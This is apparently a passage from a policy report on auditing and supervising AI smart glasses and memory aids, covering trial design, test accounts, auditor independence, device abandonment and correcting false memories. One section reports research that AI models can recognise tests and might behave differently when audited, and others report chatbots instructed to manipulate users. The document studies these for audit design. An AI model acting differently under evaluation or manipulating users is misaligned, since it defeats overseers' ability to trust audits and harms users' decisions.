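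Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what the audit will measure and how large an effect would count as a problem. An auditor who tested twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and a provider could wait for the results and pick the one outcome that looked harmless. The threshold should depend on the stakes. A rise of five percentage points in visits might be a sensible limit for a café but far too generous for a lender that charges high interest. Stricter thresholds require larger trials, because halving the effect a trial has to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs.

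The plan should also state how small an effect must be before the auditor may call the feature harmless. Otherwise a provider can run a trial too small to detect an effect and present the result as proof of safety.

### Recording what the system shows

Next, the auditor makes synchronized recordings of what reaches the device's sensors and what the device presents to the user. For glasses without a display, these are the camera and microphone input and the speaker output. For a memory aid, they are the original recording and the summary.

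The auditor can check overlays as Xiu and Gorlatova do, by listing the meaningful items in each picture, such as words and arrows, and looking for any that are missing, added or changed. In one of their examples, a mirrored 3 laid over a highway sign turns exit 3 into exit 8.

This comparison would miss the brightening of a sponsored café, so the auditor also has to compare brightness, size and timing. Glasses with transparent lenses may never produce a combined picture. For these, the auditor can ask the provider for a log of everything the display drew, or put a camera where the wearer's eye would be. The log is more precise, but the provider writes it, so the auditor should check parts of it against the camera footage.

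Providers' explanations are a poor substitute for recordings. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, the stated reason was that the user had commented on similar videos.

### Matched test profiles

To test whether a system treats people differently, an auditor runs pairs of test accounts that differ in a single respect, because recordings from one account can't show this. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, did this on TikTok in December 2025. They paired simulated users aged 16 or 17 with others aged 20 or 21, and gave both members of each pair the same gender, the same interest and a German internet address. For an hour a day over ten days, software watched and liked videos about that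 interest and skipped the rest. The researchers analysed three pairs, whose interests were beauty, fitness and gaming. TikTok showed these accounts 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising.

EU law bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but it defines an advertisement as something a platform takes money to promote. TikTok appeared to comply with that rule. It showed the minors' accounts only 28 such advertisements, which did not consistently match their interests. It also showed them 237 videos in which a creator or brand promoted a product without paying TikTok, and these closely matched their interests. For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 such videos were about beauty (92%), compared with 5 of 89 for the other two minors (6%). An auditor who left out these videos would have missed nearly nine tenths of the advertising shown to these accounts.

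Solarova and colleagues emphasise that this matching was five to eight times stronger than the matching of paid advertisements to adults. But the adults' accounts also saw closely matched promotional videos, so TikTok's feed probably matches these videos to everyone's interests and doesn't single out minors. The study also had only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it is hard to rule out a quirk of a single account. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, after the AI model had trouble classifying its videos. That was reasonable, but an audit plan should say in advance when the auditor may exclude data.

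To adapt the method to glasses, an auditor could play the same recording of a street, with matching location and movement data, to dozens of pairs of accounts. One account in each pair might have a history of looking at expensive shops. If only those accounts got labels for expensive cafés, the auditor would know that the software uses gaze history to choose labels.

Test accounts can break a platform's terms of service. The TikTok researchers relied on a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) that protects research into systemic risks, but that provision covers only very large platforms and search engines. Someone testing smart glasses would need permission from the provider or a similar legal right.

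### Measuring the effect on people

Test accounts show what a system does, but not whether it changes what people do. A randomised trial can test this by assigning each person a version of a feature by chance, so that a clear difference between large groups probably comes from the feature. Experiments with AI writing assistants are a good guide to what such a trial should measure.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and its suggestions affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on two newer experiments with more than 2,500 people. Those who saw suggestions from a biased assistant moved almost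 half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots didn't prevent this shift. About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

An auditor who only counted accepted suggestions, or asked whether the assistant seemed fair, would have missed the effect on people's opinions. An auditor of glasses would make the same mistake by counting taps on a café's sponsored label and ignoring wearers who saw it and walked in ten minutes later.

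*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this kind of influence works, though the study was not designed to prove cause and effect. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they couldn't judge ideas the assistant never offered. A wearer who sees six of forty possible labels is in much the same position, so the auditor should record what the system left out as well as what it showed.

A trial also needs a baseline. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants first judged 150 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. They then repeated the task while seeing a biased AI's answers. They changed 32.72% of their judgements when the AI's answer differed from theirs, compared with 0.3% when it matched. Measuring the same people before and after takes fewer participants than comparing separate groups, but it doesn't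 suit a walk down a street, because anyone who has already walked it knows where the cafés are.

### Manipulation tests of AI models

Spoken answers from glasses resemble a chatbot's, so tests of chatbots are relevant to them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either read cards that favoured one side or talked to the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The researchers told the model either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone.

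The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who had started out disagreeing with the cards or the model.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model told to persuade | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model also affected what some people did with money. In the investment study, 52% of those who read cards staked part of a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that talked to the model. Donations to political causes and spending on supplements did not differ significantly.

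In one study's conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they had not, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. An auditor therefore can't infer a system's effect on users by counting manipulative phrases. Simulated users are also an unreliable substitute for real ones, since the same rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3% when the model talked to simulated people.

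Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a trial in Britain would not be enough to clear a product for sale in India.

The study has limits as a model for audits. The cards were one-sided, so the study measured what a conversation adds to biased information, not the total influence on people. It used only text. Google was also testing its own product, though Akbulut and colleagues published their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

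Persuasion that sounds honest can also be a problem. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which AI models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims. Personalising the messages had little effect. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so an auditor should check whether the answers are true as well as whether they change people's minds.

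### Recall and endorsement

After the trial, the auditor tests what participants remember, since AI videos of edited pictures roughly doubled false memories in the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. The test should wait at least a week, because people use memory aids over months. The auditor would ask each participant to describe the street, then ask about particular shops and how sure they are of each answer. The auditor would then compare the answers with the raw recording. Some participants should take only the delayed test, because an earlier one could change what they remember. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out before the delayed test, the auditor has to recruit a quarter more than the test needs.

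The next step is to tell people exactly what the device did and ask whether they endorse it, because whether an influence is undue depends on good evidence of endorsement. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. An auditor could use the same method to make sure people understand before asking for their judgement. Each person should see the raw and displayed versions of their own walk side by side.

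Users can be satisfied with a system, or raise no objection to it, without endorsing its influence. The people who called the biased suggestions balanced didn't know about the bias. In the experiment described in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults could edit AI-written paragraphs until these reflected their own opinions. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. Some may have been satisfied with the text, but others may have just wanted to finish. Providers would likewise be wrong to count unchanged settings as approval.

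### Groups that an average hides

A feature can seem harmless on average but seriously harm a few people. Suppose the sponsored business is a bookmaker and a tenth of wearers have a gambling problem. If brightening the shop raises visits from 10% to 30% among these wearers and has no effect on anyone else, the overall rise is two percentage points. A trial with about 1,400 people per group would probably miss it. But about 60 people with a gambling problem in each group would be enough to detect their 20-point rise, if the auditor had planned to analyse them separately.

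The auditor should choose a few groups in advance, based on who could lose most, and recruit extra people from them. For a memory aid, these would include people with dementia. Searching through dozens of groups afterwards would produce false alarms.

For ethical reasons, an auditor shouldn't run such tests by sending people with a gambling problem to a real bookmaker. A staged street with play money would be safer, though people may behave differently when no real money is at stake. The auditor should stop the trial if participants become distressed.

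### Repeating the audit

An audit's results apply only to the version tested. Recording the streams and running test profiles can be largely automated, so a provider could repeat both after every update. It could also rerun fixed sets of questions, such as DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests for flattery and tricks that keep users talking. These checks are easy to repeat, but they can't show whether a person changes their mind.

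Trials with people cost much more than automatic checks. The auditor should run one after any change to a channel on the auditor's list, such as a new type of sponsor or a new rule for choosing labels, and after any automatic check that gives a noticeably different result. For systems that learn continuously, the auditor should also set a date for the next trial, because there may never be a single update large enough to trigger one.

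### A worked audit of the glasses

Suppose an auditor examines a pair of display glasses and finds a contract under which a café pays the provider for each visit. Recordings show that the glasses make the café's shopfront brighter than the others, without marking it as sponsored. The auditor wants to know whether the brightening changes where people go, and whether a "paid" tag would alter that effect.

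Past data suggest that about 30% of people on this street would enter the café anyway. The auditor wants an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting a rise to 35%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,374

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much visits vary by chance, and 0.05 is the increase the trial is designed to detect. With three groups, the trial needs 4,122 people. Each person walks the street once on the same errand, and the auditor records whether they enter the café.

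| Display | Visits out of 1,374 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: all shopfronts equally bright | 412 | 30.0% |
| Labelled: café brighter, with a "paid" tag | 455 | 33.1% |
| Hidden: café brighter, no tag | 500 | 36.4% |

The differences matter more than the totals. The 95% intervals show the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
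|---|---|---|
| Hidden against neutral | 6.4 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| Labelled against neutral | 3.1 | −0.3 to 6.6 |
| Hidden against labelled | 3.3 | −0.3 to 6.8 |

The auditor may conclude that brightening the café without a tag sent more people there. The best estimate is about one extra visit for every 16 wearers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the auditor's three comparisons. But the trial doesn't prove that the rise was at least five points, because the interval goes down to 2.9. The five-point figure determined the size of the trial and is not a finding.

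The auditor cannot conclude that the tag works. Hidden sponsorship had a significant effect and labelled sponsorship did not, but the interval for the difference between the two groups includes zero. The tag may have made no difference, or it may have removed the whole effect. The auditor also cannot call labelled sponsorship harmless, because the data are compatible with a rise of up to 6.6 points.

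To detect a 3.3-point difference between the hidden and labelled groups at the same statistical power, the auditor would need about 3,300 people in each. That is a large trial for one café but a reasonable one for a feature that millions of people will use.

The uncertainty about the tag also matters legally. The EU's ban on manipulative AI requires that a practice impair people's decisions, and the trial doesn't establish that hiding the payment did this.

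The hidden version already counted as undue by default, and the trial measures how much it matters. If most people in the hidden group object when the auditor explains what happened, the influence is undue. If many don't answer, the auditor should report how many and not assume they had no objection.

A smaller trial could have hidden the problem. With 100 people in each group, 30 visits with the neutral display and 36 with hidden sponsorship would give an interval from −7 to 19 points. A provider could truthfully report "no significant effect", although the data would also fit an effect three times larger than the one in the full trial. Very small samples can also produce false alarms. In the TikTok study, the paid advertisements shown to the minor interested in gaming counted as significantly matched based on 3 advertisements out of 7, and the researchers rightly declined to rely on that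 result.

### Software that recognises a test

An audit can mislead if the system behaves differently during it. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. On the road, they produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A provider of glasses that brighten sponsored items could likewise turn off the brightening for any account that looked like an auditor's.

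An AI model can behave differently during an audit without anyone at the provider intending it. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 conversations and task records. Given one test and one record of real use, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but an auditor can't rule it out.

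Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by buying glasses in ordinary shops, using accounts with a normal history, and recording real streets instead of laboratory scenes. They can also deliberately vary the clues that might reveal a test, such as the age of the account. If the software brightens a café less for a day-old account than for a year-old one, something about new accounts affects its behaviour, and the auditor should find out what. The best check is to compare the test results with recordings that ordinary customers have agreed to share, although these also capture bystanders.

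### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that ChatGPT joined the list of services covered in August 2026, so the requirement now applies to at least one AI assistant.

The first audits relied heavily on documents and on what the platforms told the auditors. Solarova and colleagues reviewed the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found that YouTube's auditors said they had validated its method for telling minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure. Meta's auditors accepted users' self-reported ages. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not tell whether its feed controls had worked throughout the year, and gave it a negative conclusion. The other platforms received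 positive conclusions on weaker evidence, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be vague.

Other reviews support this criticism. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audit reports on nineteen platforms and search engines and found serious weaknesses in how auditors verified transparency data. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) describes auditors as reluctant to interpret the law or to assess the risks of recommendation systems.

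Users can also learn very little from a platform's compliance with the letter of the law. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, auditors found that all eight platforms it compared had met their duty to let creators label commercial content. Yet creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 promotional videos that TikTok showed to the minors' test accounts. Both results can be correct, because the law requires platforms to offer a labelling tool but doesn't make them responsible for missing labels.

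Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the share of individual obligations with a negative audit conclusion fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, although 19 platforms still had at least one. Compact treats this as a sign of better compliance. However, the figures come from KPMG, one of the auditors, and more lenient auditing could produce the same trend.

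*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) explains that FTI Consulting, the social network X's first auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on how a platform managed systemic risks. X declined to follow its recommendations and hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on any duty that the European Commission was investigating, in line with guidance from an industry group it belongs to. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence an auditor hasn't seen. That is a fair reason to leave the legal verdict to the Commission, but it doesn't justify withholding test results.

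Some EU rules require companies to change auditors to keep them from becoming too close to their clients. The problem is that the platform chooses the replacement. Providers should arguably still pay for audits, since they profit from the product and the public should not have to cover the cost of checking it. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how they could pay without choosing the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to commission pollution audits. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

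A regulator could audit AI glasses in the same way. Providers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign the auditor, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the tests. Sponsorship contracts could go into a confidential annex, but the audit plan, the number of participants and the intervals should be public. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of DSA reports that lets outsiders compare platforms from year to year. A similar library for glasses would make it easier to notice when a provider's results improved only after a change of auditor.

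Independent researchers also need their own access to unpublished data. Since 2025, EU rules have set out how approved researchers can request it from very large platforms, but no equivalent rules cover the makers of smart glasses or memory aids. Without this access, outsiders can buy a device and record what it shows, but they can't read the contract that led the company to make one café look brighter than the others.

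## Supervision after a product is on sale

After an audit or approval, a provider can still change how a product affects its users by sending an update or signing a new sponsor, and the provider may be sold or fail. Limitless, which made a recording pendant, stopped selling it when Meta bought the company in December 2025, and promised existing customers at least another year of support. Earlier that year, Humane gave owners of its AI Pin ten days' notice before shutting down the servers the pin needed. No authority checks the answers most AI glasses give before they go on sale, so supervision starts only once people own them.

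### The Dutch warning

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested the six pairs of camera glasses in September and October 2026 and published the results in November. It tested two pairs in staged situations where someone's safety was at stake, including the emergency in which one pair repeatedly said that an ambulance was on its way. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that the glasses also made mistakes with medicine leaflets and extreme weather warnings. In another test, a man showed a pair an AI-made picture of a young girl and said he wanted a date. The glasses gave him tips and, when he said that the age gap was rather large, advised him to ask her age, according to Nieuws.nl's *Camerabril kan gevaarlijk zijn, waarschuwt privacywaakhond AP* (2026).

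*The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that only one pair had a recording light that was easy to notice from a distance. Five kept recording with the light covered, although the manufacturers said this should be impossible. One pair sent data to a server in China, although its privacy statement named Singapore. Several had a flaw that let someone nearby take control without the owner's login details, then use the camera or retrieve recordings.

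The AP advised consumers not to buy such glasses for general use, but it did not name the models because it had tested only a sample. Withholding the names avoids making six products look worse than untested competitors, but it also means that people who own the vulnerable glasses can't find out that a stranger could switch on their camera. The AP could instead give the makers a deadline to fix the flaw (security researchers often allow 90 days) and then publish the names.

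In Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), Evelyn Austin, the Dutch digital rights group's director, argues that consumers can get product reviews elsewhere and that the AP should go much further, enforcing privacy law by getting the glasses off the market. The AP told the news agency ANP that it doesn't rule out a ban, but that a ban would have to be lawful, workable and proportionate, and take account of blind and partially sighted users.

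Austin is right that buying advice is a weak response to a flaw that lets strangers operate a camera. But privacy law allows the AP to stop a company from processing data, which is different from recalling a product. Ireland's regulator also normally leads on companies whose EU headquarters are there, such as Meta. Orders aimed at particular faults would be easier to defend in court than a general ban, and would let blind users keep their glasses.

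### Eye implants without a maker

The Argus II retinal implant had official approval, but that didn't keep it working. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced the picture to a pattern for 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw rough shapes in black, white and grey, enough for some to follow the stripes of a crosswalk. The implant was approved in Europe in 2011 and in the US in 2013. The US approval came under an exemption for rare conditions that requires only a "probable benefit", according to *Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026). By then the maker, Second Sight, had raised more than $200 million, half of it from public bodies, according to Scientific American's *FDA Approves First Retinal Implant*.

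More than 350 people received Second Sight's eye implant. Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) reports that the company wrote to users in July 2019 to say it was ending production but that the level of support would not change. In March 2020 it ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold its equipment, without telling the users. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, learned of the layoffs when he called his rehabilitation therapist. Later, when his doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, he could not find out whether it was safe for him to have an MRI scan.

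Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that Jeroen Perk was left without artificial vision or support when his processing unit broke in November 2020. Second Sight still had some spare glasses and processing units, but it wrote to users about them only after journalists began investigating. Even when the company was financially healthy, nobody could repair the part inside the eye. Barbara Campbell's implant failed permanently in 2013 while she was changing trains in a New York subway station.

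Second Sight merged with another company in 2022, and *Visual Neurorestoration* lists its successor, Cortigent, as the company behind the Argus II. A new owner can also rescue a product. The French company that developed the PRIMA retinal chip became insolvent too, but Science Corporation bought the technology in 2024 and continued developing it. Patients had no control in either case over what the buyer would support.

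### A trial implant removed

In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant made by the US company NeuroVista. It recorded her brain activity, and a handheld unit used coloured lights to show how likely a seizure was, which gave her time to take medication. Fifteen people received the device.

NeuroVista ran out of money, and the participants were told to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers, offering to remortgage their house. She was the last participant to give up the implant, and did so against her wishes. In 2023 Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook, the neurologist who led the trial, argued that forced removals like hers may violate human rights, because the device had become part of who she was.

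Leaving the implant in place also had risks. Infections can develop around implants, batteries run down, and no engineer would have been available if the software failed. Leggett could have weighed those risks herself, but somebody would have had to pay for her care, and who pays needs to be settled before surgery. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research ethics, requires sponsors and researchers to arrange in advance to provide for participants who still need a treatment that proved beneficial and reasonably safe. The declaration isn't law, and an insolvent sponsor can't keep such a promise unless it has set the money aside. The man with ALS who keeps a full-time job with the help of a trial speech implant depends on such arrangements.

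Specialists have only recently defined what it means to abandon a patient with a neurological device. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that Michael Okun's group reviewed 734 articles and found 7 relevant. The group then developed a definition under which a company abandons patients if it omits fundamental parts of consent, stops reasonable support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, or ignores immediate safety needs. Second Sight's silence about its collapse fits the definition well. Leggett's case is less clear, because whether a failed trial counts as abandonment depends on the circumstances. The labelled lifetime is also a loophole, since a company could shorten its obligations by printing an earlier date.

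### Who can order what

In the EU, four kinds of regulator have powers over mediating systems.

| Regulator | What it can order | What it may be unable to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Repairs, recalls, withdrawal from sale | Products sold without a medical purpose |
| Data protection | An end to data processing, deletion, fines | Dangerous answers that involve no personal data |
| Product safety and consumer protection | Recalls of dangerous products, an end to misleading sales practices | Influence that endangers nobody and affects no purchase |
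| AI | An end to banned practices, correction or withdrawal of high-risk systems | Most everyday glasses and memory aids |

The false ambulance message shows how a product may not clearly belong to any one regulator. Glasses sold for general use are not medical devices, and Emotiv's headset fell outside the Chilean health authority's jurisdiction for the same reason. The message may not have involved personal data, and a general assistant is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act. Product safety law fits best, but in the Netherlands a different authority enforces it for most consumer goods. A third authority supervises the security of wireless devices, including flaws like the one that let strangers take control.

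The companies can also pass responsibility to one another, or to the wearer. The German consumer federation vzbv sued Ray-Ban's owner, Luxottica, in November 2026 because its online shop doesn't warn buyers that they may be legally responsible for data the glasses collect about other people. vzbv has started separate proceedings against Meta over its advertising and the recording light. German law bans devices especially suited to covert recording, but the agency that enforces the ban doesn't consider glasses with an indicator light to be such devices. In the Dutch tests, a sticker defeated the light on five of six pairs, which weakens the agency's reasoning.

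Legislators could close much of this gap by keeping the authority that first receives a report responsible until another accepts the case in writing, and by requiring the product safety authority to take any case that nobody else accepts. The company that controls the product's updates should be responsible to the user for the whole product, even if it bought the AI model from someone else.

Powers also matter little if regulators seldom use them. Security Management reports that the AP issued six fines and four orders backed by penalty payments in 2024, across everything it supervises.

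### Incident reports and logs

Makers of medical devices in the EU must report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, and serious threats to public health within two. Providers of AI glasses and memory aids could follow the same deadlines. Reportable incidents should include dangerous advice, alterations the user did not choose, and summaries that contradict the recording on an important point, such as a dose. Carers and bystanders should also be able to report incidents, because users may not notice changes in their own behaviour. Regulators would still need to repeat audits, because few people will report influence they did not detect.

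An inspector investigating the ambulance message would need the question, the reply, the software version, and a record of whether the glasses had tried to place a call. Keeping this for every user would create a detailed record of people's lives. Providers should therefore keep only old software versions, ranking rules and sponsorship contracts for several years, since these expose no user. The record of what each person saw or heard should stay on that person's device for perhaps 30 days. When something goes wrong, the user could freeze that record and choose whether to share it, and the provider would have to preserve any matching material on its servers.

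### Reviewing updates and suspending features

Providers should release security fixes immediately and do any review afterwards, but they should review an update that changes what people perceive or recall before releasing it. For example, if a provider shortens its memory aid's answers to make them easier to follow, it can rerun a fixed set of test recordings to check whether the new version drops "with food" from a nurse's medication instructions. The provider should also compare each version with the one the user originally accepted, to catch changes that build up over several updates.

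US law offers a way to limit the delay. A medical device maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future software changes, including the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. Glasses do not go through this approval, but a provider could still file a similar plan with the regulator and publish the test results. Unforeseen changes would need a separate review.

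If a feature proves dangerous, a regulator should be able to suspend it without disabling the rest of the product. For the Dutch glasses, that could mean blocking saved video and emergency advice while a blind user can still have signs read aloud. On a memory aid, the regulator could stop the AI's answers and leave the recordings available. An adaptive brain stimulator would switch to its tested fixed dose. This only works if engineers separate the features before the product goes on sale. In some glasses, the reading function may use the same servers and model as the faulty advice, and the regulator would then have to weigh the danger against the loss of the reading function. An urgent suspension should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator justifies extending it, because a mistaken suspension also harms users.

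### Paying for continued support

Akodad and colleagues call for mandatory "exit insurance" or another way to guarantee continued access to devices for rare conditions. For the Argus II, ten years of support for 350 users would have cost roughly $17.5 million, or $50,000 each, if support cost $5,000 per user per year. The total is less than a tenth of what Second Sight had raised by 2013, but the cost per user is about a third of the implant's price of roughly $150,000. Small companies may abandon a device for a rare disease if they have to fund this alone. Public funders that pay for development could reasonably contribute to the reserve, and an insurer could spread the risk across many makers.

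Money for support has to be held outside the company, where creditors can't reach it, but it won't help if nobody can build the parts. The maker should therefore also deposit designs, software and repair instructions with a third party that can release them if support ends. Publishing the MRI safety information would have cost almost nothing and could have answered Doerr's question.

EU rules give users some protection when a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Since 2025, medical device manufacturers have had to give six months' notice before they stop supplying a device if this could seriously harm patients, but the rule doesn't require them to pay for repairs. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of security updates for other connected products. These updates may not keep a memory aid working once its servers shut down, which is another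 reason to let users export their recordings.

### When the memory itself has changed

Chile's Supreme Court could order Emotiv to delete brain data, but a court order cannot remove a false memory. Psychologists have had some success weakening false memories. Aileen Oeberst and colleagues (2021) worked with 52 people whose parents helped invent plausible childhood events. After three highly suggestive interviews, the rate of false memories reached 56%. Interviewers then explained that such memories can come from family stories or photographs, and that repeated questioning can create them. The rate fell to about 25%. A year later, after the researchers had revealed the deception, it was 5%. The warnings weakened memories of real events less.

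Smaller errors are harder to remove completely. In a 2014 review, Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay found that warning people after they had received misinformation reduced its effect to less than half, on average. Andrew Clark and colleagues (2012) used doctored videos to convince people that they had performed actions they had not. When the researchers admitted the deception, people's belief in the actions fell more than their feeling of remembering them. Similarly, a user who learns that software added a smile to her wedding video may accept the correction but still remember the smile.

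These results suggest how a provider should respond if it discovers that its memory aid has altered records. It should tell affected users which of their records changed and when, and show them the original beside the altered version. A general notice about "an issue with some summaries" would leave them unsure which memories to doubt. Someone independent should be available to go through the material with them, because the provider has an interest in playing down the change, and an abusive partner could use the same technique to make them doubt a true memory. People with dementia may forget the correction, so the aid has to show it whenever it retrieves that record. This procedure needs testing, since the experiments corrected memories after weeks and a faulty memory aid might mislead someone for years.

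The user may also need to undo decisions based on the false record. If she gave an altered summary to the police or a family court, the provider should supply a signed correction that she can pass on.

Compensation will be difficult to get where the only damage is a changed memory. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm and the destruction or corruption of private data, which could include the editing of a recording. It probably would not cover a false memory that causes no recognised illness or other listed damage. Where the directive does apply, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, so a provider that destroyed its logs could weaken its own defence.
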